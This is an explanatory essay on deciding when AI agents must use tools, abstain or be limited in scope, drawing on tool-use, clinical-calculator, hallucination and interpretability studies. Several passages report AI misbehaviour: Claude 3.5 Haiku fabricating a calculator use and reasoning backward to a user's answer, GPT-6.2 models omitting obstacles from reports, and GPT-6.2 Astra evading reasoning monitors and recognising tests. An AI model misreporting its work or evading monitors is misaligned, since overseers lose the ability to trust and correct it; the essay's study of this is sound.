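Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) distinguish need, utility and affordability in *To Call or Not to Call*, which shares its main title with the study by Shi and colleagues. A model needs a tool if it fails to do the task adequately alone. The tool's utility is the change in the model's score when it uses the tool, and a call is affordable if the gain justifies the cost. If a budget allows only *K* calls, the best policy is to spend them on the *K* tasks with the largest gains.

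In the decision rule, need corresponds to *p*, utility to *p* − *q*, and affordability to the comparison with *c*. Utility can't exceed need, since a tool can't improve an answer that is already right. Need depends only on the model and the task, whereas utility also depends on what the tool returns and how well the model uses it.

The researchers tested six open models and an April 2026 version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which newer models have since overtaken. They ran every task without the tool, with a required call, and with the model free to choose. In one test of web search, the models had to write about each of 500 people, products and other entities that users had mentioned in real conversations, such as "CDA01", the part number of an electrical component. A language model split each answer into claims and checked them on the web. The score is the average share of correct claims, and the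 percentages in the table show how often the model searched.

| Model | Never searches | Always searches | Model chooses | Best choice in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.80 (56%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Qwen3-30B-IT | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.82 (95%) | 0.87 (60%) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.83 (57%) |
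| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 (92%) | 0.85 (59%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |

All seven models scored at least as well when they had to search as when they could choose whether to. The difference was largest for Mistral, which never searched when it had the choice. For GPT-5.5, searching every time added only one point to the score, so a deployer who pays for each search would have little reason to require it.

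Search can improve some answers and spoil others, so the small gain for GPT-5.5 doesn't mean that search rarely matters. The detailed results for GPT-OSS-120B show both effects. Wu and colleagues sorted that model's answers into low, middle and high bands of accuracy. Search moved 154 of the 500 answers to a higher band and 56 to a lower one, and left 290 in the same band. Of the 150 answers already in the high band, 48 (32%) fell to a lower one. A search for an obscure name may return pages about something else, and a model that would have answered correctly from memory may then repeat what it finds there.

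The last column of the table is an upper limit because it uses the higher-scoring of the two answers to each question, and nobody can know in advance which one that will be. GPT-5.5 also answers with some randomness, so the better of two runs would beat the average run even if search made no difference. Its score of 0.94 in that column therefore exaggerates what a better policy could achieve. The scores are also uncertain because the researchers compared the automatic judge with people on only 100 samples.

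On plain multiplications, a model that used a calculator successfully made almost no errors. But on GSM-Hard, a set of 1,319 school-style word problems with very large numbers, the calculator sometimes lowered accuracy. Llama-3.2-3B solved 14% of the problems when it could call the calculator on at most a fifth of them, 4% when the limit was four fifths, and 2% when there was no limit and it called the calculator on 97% of them. For this model, *q* is higher than *p*, so requiring the calculator would be a mistake.

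A deployer should narrowly define the class of subtasks that requires a tool. "Multiply these two numbers" is a good class for a mandatory calculator, but "answer any question that contains numbers" is too broad, because the model still has to turn a word problem into an expression, which the calculator can't do.

Wu and colleagues also trained small classifiers on the open models' activations. The classifiers that predicted need were generally more accurate than the models' own statements about whether they needed help. The classifiers that predicted utility were much less reliable, and adding a description of the tool did not consistently improve them. This makes sense, because activations before a call can hold information about the model's own knowledge but little about what a search engine will return. A deployer may be able to estimate *p* from the model's activations, but has to measure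 *q* by running the model with the tool.

### Class rules, gates and checks

A deployer can require a tool in several ways. A class rule sends every subtask of a given kind to the tool. With a gate, a probe or a simple property of the input determines whether each case goes to the tool. With a check, the model answers first and the tool verifies its answer.

The tax example shows what a gate has to achieve. The table assumes that the tax service is equally accurate for all services and that the gate costs nothing.

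| Policy | Average cost per invoice |
|---|---|
| Always rely on the model | €1.56 |
| Always look the rate up | €0.70 |
| Gate that identifies every special-rate service | €0.43 |
| Gate that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the rest | €0.68 |
| Gate that catches 70% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the rest | €0.80 |

A perfect gate would save the firm 27 cents per invoice compared with looking up every rate. A gate that misses 20% of the special cases saves almost nothing, and one that misses 30% costs more than looking up every rate. The firm should set the gate to flag any doubtful invoice, because a false alarm wastes only 30 cents while a missed case costs €11.30 on average. A list of services with special rates, written in ordinary code, might do this better than a probe. The mechanistic finding would then have helped the firm design the gate, but no one would need to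 read the model's activations while it processes invoices.

Addition should always go to a calculator, because a gate that decides when to use one saves no work. The obvious gate would calculate the carry potential and send the sum to the calculator when the potential is close to a whole number. In 123 + 392 + 136, the carry potential for the hundreds column is (23 + 92 + 36)/100, or 1.51. To get that figure, the harness has to add everything to the right of the column, which leaves only the hundreds to add. A probe could estimate the potential from the model's activations instead, but it would make mistakes and use more compute than the calculator.

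Gates are more useful when the tool is slow or expensive, or when it spoils answers that the model would have got right. Web search can meet all three conditions. With the classifier for need as a gate, GPT-OSS-120B searched for 72% of the entity questions and scored 0.76, the same as when it searched for all of them. The same approach failed for Mistral on the word problems, where the gate raised calculator use from 5% to 43% of the problems and accuracy fell from 51% to 43%. Mistral may have needed help on the problems the classifier flagged, but the calculator evidently didn't provide it.

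Checks are useful where verifying an answer is easier than producing it. For example, a simple program can't decide which lines of an untidy timesheet belong to a particular client, but it can confirm that the hours billed to all clients add up to the hours the consultant worked that month. This check takes almost no computation, though it won't catch every error, since two mistakes can cancel out.

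For a multiplication, checking the answer takes as much work as calculating it, so the firm might as well use the calculator's result. It may still want the model's own answer for comparison. If the model's answer is about €3,200 and the calculator returns €320,050, something has probably gone wrong with the request. The comparison can also show how often the model would have been wrong alone, which gives the firm an up-to-date estimate of *p*. But if the model misread the hours before either calculation, the two answers will agree and both will be wrong.

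The model has to give its answer before it sees the tool's. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to find cos(23423) and multiply it by 5, and told it that the user had got 4 by hand. The model gave the cosine as 0.8 (in radians, the true value is about 0.755), and the attribution graph indicates that it worked backward, dividing the user's 4 by 5. When the researchers suppressed the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5, the model moved away from 0.8. When they suggested a different final answer, its working led to that answer instead. If the invoice agent behaved in the same way, asking it to confirm a total would be useless, because its working would lead to whatever total it was given.

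### Enforcing the rule

Putting a rule in the prompt is the weakest way to enforce it, because models often fail to follow instructions about tools closely. Sun and colleagues found that telling a model to make fewer calls also suppresses necessary ones. The models that Wu and colleagues tested often exceeded a stated limit on calls, even when the prompt gave the number remaining. A prompt is good enough when a missed call does little harm, but it does not ensure that the model uses the tool.

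A stronger measure is to force the call, where the developer's interface allows it, so that the model must call a tool before it can answer. The harness that Wu and colleagues built for Gemma-3-27B worked similarly. It instructed the model to use the search tool, and if the model declined, the harness changed the reply to a yes and sent the user's original question as the search query. A search engine can process a whole question, but a calculator given the same input would return an error. Even when a call is forced, the request may be wrong, and the model may ignore the result.

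The strongest method is to take the subtask away from the model. For an invoice, ordinary code reads the hours and the rate from the billing records, multiplies them, and enters the total, while the model writes only the covering note. The model then can't make mistakes in writing the tool request or reading the result. This works only if the firm knows in advance where the subtask will come up and has the inputs in a machine-readable form.

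Neither of the last two methods covers arithmetic that the model does in passing. Suppose the model mentions in the covering note that the client's bill is €600 lower than last month's. If it worked that out without a tool, no request passed through the harness, so there was nothing to intercept. The firm could instead have code in the harness check the finished note and hold it back if it contains an amount that matches neither the firm's records nor the result of a logged call.

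The harness should keep the log, because a model's own account of its tool use is unreliable. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for cos(23423) without suggesting an answer, it said it had used a calculator, though it didn't have one. The attribution graph showed no sign of a real calculation, and the researchers think the model was guessing. They add that their method could have missed something. For example, the model may have favored certain digits because the cosine of a random number is most likely to be close to 1 or −1.

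The graph helps explain where the answer came from, but a log of calls is enough to show that the claim was false. To check whether the agent followed the rule, a deployer should look for a successful call with the right inputs, then compare its result with the figure on the invoice. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* counts auditable logs among the main benefits of using tools. Logging is another reason to prefer a tool when *p* and *q* are close, because an error in a logged request is much easier to trace than an error inside a network.

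Models newer than Claude 3.5 Haiku still give incomplete reports. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that in two tests both new models failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. Omitting an obstacle differs from inventing a calculator, and both models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's other alignment tests. But if an agent can't reach the tax service, recalls a rate from memory and doesn't mention the failure, it breaks the firm's rule without anyone noticing. The harness should therefore treat a failed call as a reason to stop, whatever the agent reports.

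Other findings about the same models also favor checking what the agent did over what it wrote. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes OpenAI's safety report, which found that in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its reasoning. It also showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested, so good compliance in a test may not carry over to real work. Deployers should therefore keep checking the logs after deployment.

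### Clinical calculators

Doctors use standard formulas to estimate kidney function, stroke risk and the like from a patient's details. A wrong result can lead to the wrong dose, so *L* is very large compared with the cost of a call, and the decision depends almost entirely on whether *p* is greater than *q*.

For the models that researchers have tested, tool use should usually be mandatory in medical calculations. In 2024, *MedCalc-Bench* introduced the first dataset for testing language models on these calculations and found none of the models reliable enough for clinical use. They made mistakes both in recalling the formulas and in doing the arithmetic. The purpose-built calculators that Goodell and colleagues tested removed most of the wrong answers. According to *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?*, they also did better than retrieving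 documents or running code alone. This is probably because a code interpreter fixes the arithmetic but leaves the model to supply the formula, while a dedicated calculator contains the formula.

*An LLM-Powered Clinical Calculator Chatbot Backed by Verifiable Clinical Calculators* (Kumar, Seifi and colleagues, 2025) compared a chatbot that calls verified calculators with a language model used alone, and separated calculation errors from other errors.

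| Requests written in | Right answers, alone → with calculators | Calculation errors, alone → with calculators |
|---|---|---|
| Full sentences | 61.8% → 86.4% | 16.8% → 0% |
| Medical shorthand | 62.0% → 79.2% | 18% → 2.4% |

With full sentences, *p* was 38.2% and *q* was 13.6%, so the calculators were clearly worth using. The remaining errors all had causes other than calculation. With shorthand, *q* rose to 20.8%. A hospital that tested such a system on full sentences and then gave it to doctors who write in shorthand would expect about a third fewer errors than it got. Kumar and colleagues say their chatbot is not ready for clinical use.

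*MedMCP-Calc* (2026) describes where the other errors can come from. To succeed on its tasks, a model has to choose the right calculator, retrieve accurate patient data, understand the rules of the calculation and then do the arithmetic. If a model did each step correctly 95% of the time, and its mistakes were independent, it would get 81% of cases right. Perfect arithmetic would raise that to only 86%. The models in the study had particular trouble choosing a calculator when the question was vague.

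The models also tended to avoid tools for arithmetic when using them was optional. Models that reasoned at length before answering were more accurate with numbers, but in Qwen3-235B the extra reasoning lowered another score on the same benchmark from 38.3 to 30.6. The researchers think the model relied too much on its internal knowledge instead of using its tools. This is a reason to route calculations outside the model, since a model that reasons better may also be more likely to skip the tool.

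The calculators can be wrong too. *AgentMD* used language models to turn published research into more than 2,000 clinical calculators. The system answered 87.7% of the clinical risk questions in RiskQA correctly, compared with 40.9% for GPT-4 alone. However, the 100 calculators that the researchers examined passed only 91.6% of their unit tests, which check that a program gives the expected result. Even a model that used the calculators correctly could therefore get wrong answers. Experts can check every line of code for a handful of formulas that a hospital uses every day, but doing this for 2,000 calculators is much harder.

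A model trained to write the code itself doesn't need a separate library of calculators. *Improving Medical Calculation of LLMs with Embedded Coding* (2026) takes this approach, but warns that its system may not work for formulas or clinical rules that were absent from its training data. A hospital that adopts a new risk score would therefore need to measure *p* and *q* again for that score, even if the system had an excellent record on the old ones.

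Most of these error rates come from models released in 2025 or earlier, and a leading model of late 2026 may calculate much better without help. That would weaken the case for a calculator only if *p* fell below *q*, and better models also tend to write better requests. Mechanistic evidence about how a model multiplies is unlikely to affect the decision, because a verified calculator does that step almost perfectly and uses very little compute. Evidence about how the model reads a patient's notes could matter more. If researchers found that a model relies on a drug's usual dose when the note gives an unusual one, the hospital would know to take the dose from the prescription record instead.

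The review only recommends that validated tools do the computing. Utah's pilot for renewing prescriptions comes closer to a mandatory rule, since the state requires a drug-interaction screen on every renewal. A hospital that writes its own rule should name the approved calculator and its version, because a requirement to "use a calculator" would also allow one that fails one in twelve of its tests.

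## When a model should abstain

A tool can't help if it does the subtask worse than the model, or if nobody can check its answer. Suppose the consultancy bills a client for a training day that was partly a museum tour. Two tax rates could apply, and the tax service has no category for such an event. A web search might return a forum post with an answer, but neither the agent nor the harness could tell whether it was right, so the agent should pass the invoice to the firm's accountant.

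This is abstention and not delegation, because no tool returns a result and the invoice has to wait for the accountant's decision.

### Chow's rule

The standard rule for abstaining comes from research on machines that sort patterns and may reject the ones they are unsure of. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best way to decide which to reject. With *p* and *L* again standing for the chance of an error and the loss from one, and *A* for the cost of abstaining, the system should answer only if

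*p* < *A*/*L*

*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* gives the general rule that a model should abstain when the expected loss from answering exceeds the loss from abstaining.

If a question to the accountant costs the firm €6 and a wrong invoice costs €40, the threshold for asking is an error rate of 6/40, or 15%. The model picks the wrong rate for ordinary services 1% of the time, so answering costs an average of 40 cents and the agent should answer. It is wrong 30% of the time for services with special rates, so answering costs an average of €12 and the agent should ask.

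A tool adds a third option, with the cost *qL* + *c* from the rule for mandatory tools. If the tax service charges 50 cents and gets 20% of these odd cases wrong, using it costs €8.50, so asking the accountant is still cheaper. If it got only 10% wrong, using it would cost €4.50, and the agent should delegate. *A* should also include the cost of the accountant's mistakes. A 2% error rate would add 80 cents to the €6.

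Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from how the number of rejections changes with the threshold. Suppose raising the threshold from 10% to 15% lets the agent answer 40 more questions in every 1,000. Each of those answers has a 10% to 15% chance of being wrong, so the change adds four to six errors.

This assumes that the firm knows *p* for each question. It could estimate *p* from how confident the model sounds, or from what researchers have learned about how models decide whether to answer.

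### The "can't answer" circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues traced that decision in Claude 3.5 Haiku with prompts about Michael Batkin, a name the model does not recognize. Given the bare text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", the model continues with "pickleball", which is sensible because ordinary text would name a sport next. Anthropic had trained the model to avoid guessing in chats, so when a user asks there which sport Batkin plays, it apologizes and replies that it can't find a definitive record of such a person.

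The attribution graphs suggest that this works in four steps:

1. Features that are active in any chat with a user switch on a group of "can't answer" features, so declining is the default.
2. An unfamiliar name activates "unknown name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" features.
3. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates features for that person, which in turn activate "known entity" and "known answer" features.
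4. These suppress the "can't answer" and "unknown name" features, and the model answers "Basketball".

With Batkin, only the first two steps happen. The word "sport" still activates features that favor naming a sport, but the "can't answer" features outweigh them.

Interventions mostly supported this account. When the researchers strengthened the "known answer" features in the Batkin question, the model named an apparently random sport, sometimes chess. When they weakened the same features in the Jordan question, it sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical". However, activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the Jordan question. The interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, so the circuit is probably only part of the mechanism.

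The circuit responds to whether the model recognizes a name, even when the model lacks the fact being asked for. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which Karpathy did not write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, it said it could not confidently name one. Some of the "known answer" and "known entity" features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan, and none of the "known answer" features were active for Batson. Suppressing the "known answer" features in the Karpathy question eventually made the model decline. This is good evidence about one invented answer, but it doesn't show how many of Haiku's other invented answers arise this way.

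### The same signal in other models

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found similar features in two of Google's Gemma 2 models. One feature responds to players, films, cities and songs the model can recall facts about, and another to those it can't, including the misspelled "Michael Joordan". Strengthening the second feature made the smaller model decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown subjects. It also reduced later parts of the network's attention to the name, which the model uses to retrieve facts about the subject. The effects were similar but weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B. The features came from Gemma models without chat training but also affected refusals in the chat versions, so chat training probably connected refusal to a signal that already existed.

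A newer model gives similar results. In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) asked Gemma 4 12B about Polish athletes. The model declined 24% of questions about well-known athletes and 73% of questions about obscure or invented ones. When its activations were pushed toward "unfamiliar", it declined every question about the well-known athletes. When they were pushed toward "familiar", it declined none of the questions about the obscure or invented ones and wrote fluent biographies of people who don't exist. Random pushes of the same size only produced broken text. The test covered 42 athletes of each type, and Brzezinka derived the familiarity direction from the same names, so the effect may be smaller on new names.

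Not every model that recognizes names links that recognition to refusal. Probes could also tell real names from invented ones in Qwen3-14B and two models built or adapted for Polish, but none of the three declined in 1,600 answers. Gemma 4 12B declined more than half the time when asked about real people but only 3% of the time when asked about cities, so its refusals depend on the type of question too. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) found a similar split among models asked about people, with some often declining and others always producing a confident biography.

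Models that can decline to answer often don't. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) asked four models about invented subjects, so declining was always the right response. How often they answered anyway depended on the relation in the question, such as which constellation a star belongs to. They invented more answers for relations where a simple linear formula can turn the model's representation of the subject into its representation of the answer (correlations of 0.58 to 0.84). A deployer therefore can't assume that a model will decline by default and has to test it on the kinds of question it will face.

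### Familiar names and errors that look like knowledge

Recognition appears in much smaller models than reliable knowledge does. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) compared the two in four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. Activations separated famous athletes from invented ones almost perfectly at every size. But when asked five times about each of 42 famous athletes, the models were correct all five times for only 0, 2, 10 and 19 of them, from the smallest model to the largest. Small models often identified the athlete correctly and then added false achievements, such as a world championship title for the footballer Robert Lewandowski. The grading was strict and penalized answers that were cut off, but a more lenient standard raised the counts only to 6, 16, 24 and 33. In 2,520 answers about famous, obscure and invented athletes, the models declined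 to answer twice and hedged once.

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) explains why such errors are hard to detect. A model that has often seen Barack Obama mentioned with Chicago may correctly answer that he studied there and wrongly answer that he was born there. Both answers come from the same association. The researchers blocked the flow of information from the subject's name and measured how much the model's answer changed. They called a wrong answer an associated error if it depended heavily on the name, and an unassociated error otherwise.

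In Llama-3-8B, detection methods separated unassociated errors from correct answers with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.93. For associated errors, the AUROCs were 0.48 to 0.69, which is roughly chance to weak. A probe on the model's activations did best in both cases.

Models can still make fewer mistakes about famous people. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested GPT, Claude and DeepSeek models on questions about scientists and found fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous one. It attributes the errors to specific associations, such as those between a scientist and an award or institution. Similarly, in Cheang and colleagues' results, Llama-3-8B was right about 52% of the most popular subjects and only 5% of the least popular. But associated errors, which are harder to detect, made up 14% of its answers about the most popular subjects, compared with 1% for the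 least popular.

### One invoice under two rules

Suppose an invoice has to go to the person at the client who approves payments. For some clients, including a local joinery and a famous carmaker, neither the firm's records nor the agent's tools can supply a name. The agent can write a name from memory or ask the consultant, and asking also costs €6.

Under the first rule, the agent uses the model's answer unless the model expresses doubt. For the joinery, the model will probably reply that it doesn't know, and the agent will ask. For the carmaker, a model that works like Claude 3.5 Haiku may recognize the company, suppress its default refusal and confidently name the finance chief. The invoice would then go to the wrong person, because a project manager approves these payments.

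The second rule takes the mechanism into account by letting the agent state a fact about a named person or company only if that fact appears in the records or in a tool's result. Under this rule, the agent asks about both clients. A gate that read familiarity from the model's activations would instead rate the carmaker as familiar and let the model answer. The mechanistic finding is useful here because it shows that familiarity is the wrong thing to measure.

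The second rule will also produce unnecessary questions, for example about the city where the carmaker has its head office. Whether the rule is worth using depends on how often the model is wrong and how often it shows doubt. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. If those rates held for 100 questions about payment contacts at well-known clients, and the model got 40 of them wrong, it would hedge about 10 of the wrong answers and 7 of the right ones.

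| Rule | Wrong invoices | Questions to the consultant | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 40 | 0 | €1,600 |
| Ask if the model hedges | 30 | 17 | about €1,300 |
| Ask unless the fact is on record | 0 | 100 | €600 |

The second rule is cheaper here, but asking only when the model hedges would be cheaper if its error rate were below about 17%. The firm should therefore measure the error rate on familiar clients separately.

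The study counted doubts that models expressed without being asked. The firm could ask the model how sure it is, but when Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew a subject, its answers leaned toward "yes" even for unknown subjects. The firm could also ask the same question several times and abstain if the answers disagree. Disagreement between answers was the most consistent predictor of errors in Brzezinka's comparison of four models, with AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.81. But Cheang and colleagues found that consistency-based methods also have trouble detecting associated errors, because a model can repeat the same false association every time.

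Models also rarely point out missing information. *Wrong with Confidence* examined 471 attempted answers to questions that left out something essential, such as what the question referred to. Only 27 stated an assumption or noted the gap, and 52% of the 471 were wrong. If the consultancy ran two workshops in March and a request mentions only "the March workshop", code in the harness should detect that two records match and make the agent ask which one is meant.

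### Scoring that rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) attributes invented answers to how developers train and test models. Some errors arise in the first stage of training, when a model learns to imitate text. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the theory predicts that the model will invent at least a fifth of birthdays. Later training could teach it to admit ignorance, but most tests discourage this. Under right-or-wrong scoring, "I don't know" earns zero, the same as a wrong answer, so even a one-in-365 guess at a birthday has a better expected score. Of the ten popular benchmarks reviewed in the paper, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

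They propose stating a confidence target *t* in each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If *p* is the chance of an error, answering pays when

(1 − *p*) − *p* × *t*/(1 − *t*) > 0

which simplifies to *p* < 1 − *t*. This is Chow's rule with 1 − *t* in place of *A*/*L*. The consultancy's threshold of 15% corresponds to a target of 0.85 and a penalty of about 5.7 points.

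This account and the circuit are compatible because they explain different things. Scoring can explain why models still guess after training, while the circuit may explain why Haiku invented a paper for Karpathy but declined to name one for Batson.

For developers, changing the scoring looks like a better remedy than strengthening a model's internal signal for unfamiliar names, which made Gemma 4 12B decline questions about every famous athlete in the test. But a model can learn to abstain from better scoring only if something distinguishes the questions it will get wrong. Cheang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B to decline 1,000 questions that had led to unassociated errors, and it then declined 82% of new ones. With associated errors, it declined only 33%. This was a small experiment on an older model, so a leading company might do much better. Kalai and colleagues support their proposal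 with a proof and a survey of benchmarks, but no training experiment.

The mechanistic findings suggest that developers should include obscure questions about famous people and companies in the new tests, as well as invented names. A test with only invented names would reward a model for recognizing names. A deployer who can't retrain the model can use the same questions to decide where the agent must ask instead of answering.

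### Abstention in the models of late 2026

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests factual recall in fields such as law, health and business. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining. Claude Fable 5.2 at its maximum setting leads with a net score of 67. It answered 79% of questions correctly, which implies that about 12% of its answers were wrong and that it declined or only partly answered the other 9%. The best models scored only slightly above zero when Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the benchmark, and the current version is harder because it omits questions that had become too easy.

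The benchmark's hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not get right. Fable 5.2's rate is roughly 57%. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rate, at 4%. A low rate alone can mislead, because a model that declined every question would score 0%. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis reported the lowest rate for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

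The net score also has a built-in confidence threshold of 0.5, because an error loses one point. Answering therefore raises the expected score whenever the model is more likely right than wrong. The consultancy's costs justify much more caution. An error costs it €40 and an abstention €6. If partial answers count as abstentions, Fable 5.2's results would cost €5.34 per question. Each question that Gemini 4 Carbon did not get right would cost an average of €7.36, because nearly all of those would be abstentions. Carbon would be cheaper if it got more than about 27% of the questions right, even though Fable 5.2 leads the ranking. These figures come from outputs alone, so they don't show whether either model has a circuit like Haiku's.

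A model can also abstain too often. After Cheang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B to decline questions on which it made unassociated errors, it also declined 29.5% of the questions it had been answering correctly. Suppose the same rates apply to the most popular subjects, where it had been getting 52 of 100 questions right. It would get about 37 right and 16 wrong, and decline 47. About 10 of the 16 errors would be associated ones, which are the hardest to detect. At the consultancy's prices, the total cost would fall from €1,920 to about €930. But if an unanswered question cost almost as much as a wrong answer, the original model would be cheaper.

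To find out whether the agent is too cautious, the firm can have the harness record each answer the model withholds and compare it with the accountant's. If fewer than 15% of the withheld answers to one type of question are wrong, the agent should start answering that type itself.

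## Limits on what a model is deployed to do

A scope limit keeps a case from reaching the agent at all, whereas an agent that abstains has already started on the case. To define a scope limit exactly, the deployer describes a set *S* of permitted cases before deployment, and the harness passes a case to the model only if it belongs to *S*. The description has to include a way of telling which cases belong. "Domestic clients only" is usable because a program can read the client's country from the firm's records, but "easy invoices only" is not, because nobody knows which invoices are easy until someone has prepared them.

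Makers of automated vehicles call the equivalent an operational design domain, meaning the stated conditions in which a system may drive, such as certain roads, areas or kinds of weather. These conditions can change during a trip, so a car also has to detect when it is about to leave its domain. An invoice's country stays the same while the agent works on it, but a long conversation can change as a trip does. For example, a client who begins by asking about an invoice may end up asking for tax advice.

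### California's limit on Waymo

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that three of its cars entered an active construction closure on US 101 on November 5, 2026. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes another incident, in which a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol officers who were conducting a traffic break on a San Francisco freeway.

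On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from all freeways in the state. *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (MyNewsLA, 2026) reports that the restriction applies to Waymo's permits for both deployment and driverless testing. Waymo said that the incidents on US 101 involved no injuries or collisions, and it paused freeway driving in its other markets too. It had already limited freeway driving to five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

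A scope limit works best when its boundary doesn't depend on the ability that is in doubt. The DMV based its freeway ban on what the cars did, and the ban covers far more than the situations in which they failed. A narrower rule against entering active construction zones would have achieved little, because the cars could have followed it only if they could already avoid those zones reliably. The freeway ban doesn't depend on that ability, since freeways are marked on any map.

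The DMV could act without knowing why the cars failed, but an explanation could have helped it choose the right boundary. If the cars have trouble detecting cones and barriers at high speed, a freeway ban covers the weakness. If they detect the barriers but plan a route past them, the same thing could happen on a city street, and the ban is too narrow. If they depend on reports of road closures that arrive late, keeping the cars off freeways during the hours when crews close lanes might be enough.

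An explanation would also help get the ban lifted. The DMV said that the cars had kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrective actions and restrictions. Waymo could try to show that its cars now pass through many work zones without a mistake. Or it could identify the cause, fix it, and test the situations in which that cause matters. The second approach might require fewer miles of driving, but it fails if the explanation is wrong.

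### Permitting what the method covers

The consultancy's agent has to read timesheets that are often too untidy for a simple program to handle. Suppose that in the firm's test, the model found the right hours on 99% of 500 timesheets in English. The usual scope limit would permit timesheets like those in the test.

Suppose researchers find that the model takes the hours from the first line containing the client's name. This works when each client has one line but fails when a client has two projects on separate lines. Under a limit based on the model's method, the firm would give the model only timesheets with one line per client and send the others to a person. Code in the harness can count the lines, so the firm can enforce the limit without relying on the model.

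The two limits differ for some timesheets. A Dutch timesheet with a single line per client falls outside the test, but the method should work on it. An English timesheet with two projects for the same client may look like those in the test, but the method fails on it. The test contained too few timesheets of this kind for the failures to lower the score much.

The argument for basing limits on the method a model uses is that the method determines which new cases count as similar to the tested ones. The model should be reliable wherever it follows the same steps and those steps give the right result.

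A cautious deployer could require both a good test score and a method known to work. A less cautious one could accept either, which would let the agent read Dutch timesheets without being tested on them. Relying on the method alone takes stronger evidence, because the deployer has to know that the model follows the same steps in Dutch. The evidence also has to cover the whole subtask. Llama-3.1-8B uses the same adder for months as for plain numbers, but it can add correctly and still name the wrong month. The firm would do better to test 50 Dutch timesheets, but a hospital can't always collect new cases so easily.

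### Two medical questions

Lindsey and colleagues made attribution graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers to short medical cases. In the clearest case, a woman 30 weeks pregnant has severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure is 162/98, and her liver enzymes are slightly raised. The user wants to know what single additional symptom to ask about, and the model suggests visual disturbances. Its other likely answer is protein in the urine. Both are signs of preeclampsia, which the prompt never names.

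The graph resembles the steps a doctor might take:

1. Features for the pregnancy, the symptoms and the test results become active.
2. Together they activate features for preeclampsia and, separately, for disorders of the gallbladder and bile ducts.
3. The preeclampsia features activate features for other signs of that condition, including the two likely answers.

Suppressing the preeclampsia features changed the model's answer to decreased appetite, a common symptom of gallbladder disease. This is good evidence that the diagnosis caused the original answer.

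In another case, a 45-year-old man has had a month of increasing fatigue and shortness of breath, and his ankles swell by evening. The model suggests asking about chest pain, which is sensible because the answer helps distinguish heart failure from acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart that is more likely to cause severe pain.

The graph gives only a partial explanation. Features for swollen ankles and breathlessness activate the heart failure features, as expected. The features for acute coronary syndrome also favor "chest", but they get only weak input from any of the man's symptoms. Lindsey and colleagues could not tell whether the model was comparing the two diagnoses or whether the danger of acute coronary syndrome influenced it. Haiku's written explanation mentions that danger, but its explanations do not always match its computation.

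These graphs are too little evidence for a hospital to decide that the model may answer the first kind of question but not the second. Each graph covers one prompt, but a scope limit has to cover a class of patients. An unclear graph may also reflect the limits of the tool that produced it rather than a fault in the model. Even fairly clear graphs can contain odd reasoning paths. In one case, a woman had a sudden severe headache, and the model sensibly suggested asking about neck stiffness, a warning sign of bleeding around the brain. Features for meningitis were also active, although meningitis was not particularly likely.

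But the hospital should test the two kinds of question differently. In the preeclampsia graph, pregnancy is by far the strongest input to the diagnosis, followed by blood pressure. Preeclampsia can also start after birth, so the hospital should check whether the model recognizes it in women who have recently had a baby, and whether it suggests preeclampsia too readily when a pregnant woman has gallstones.

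The chest-pain graph offers less guidance, so the hospital would need to test a broader set of cases. It could start by removing the man's symptoms from the case description one at a time. If the model suggests chest pain for almost any tired middle-aged man, its good answer was partly luck.

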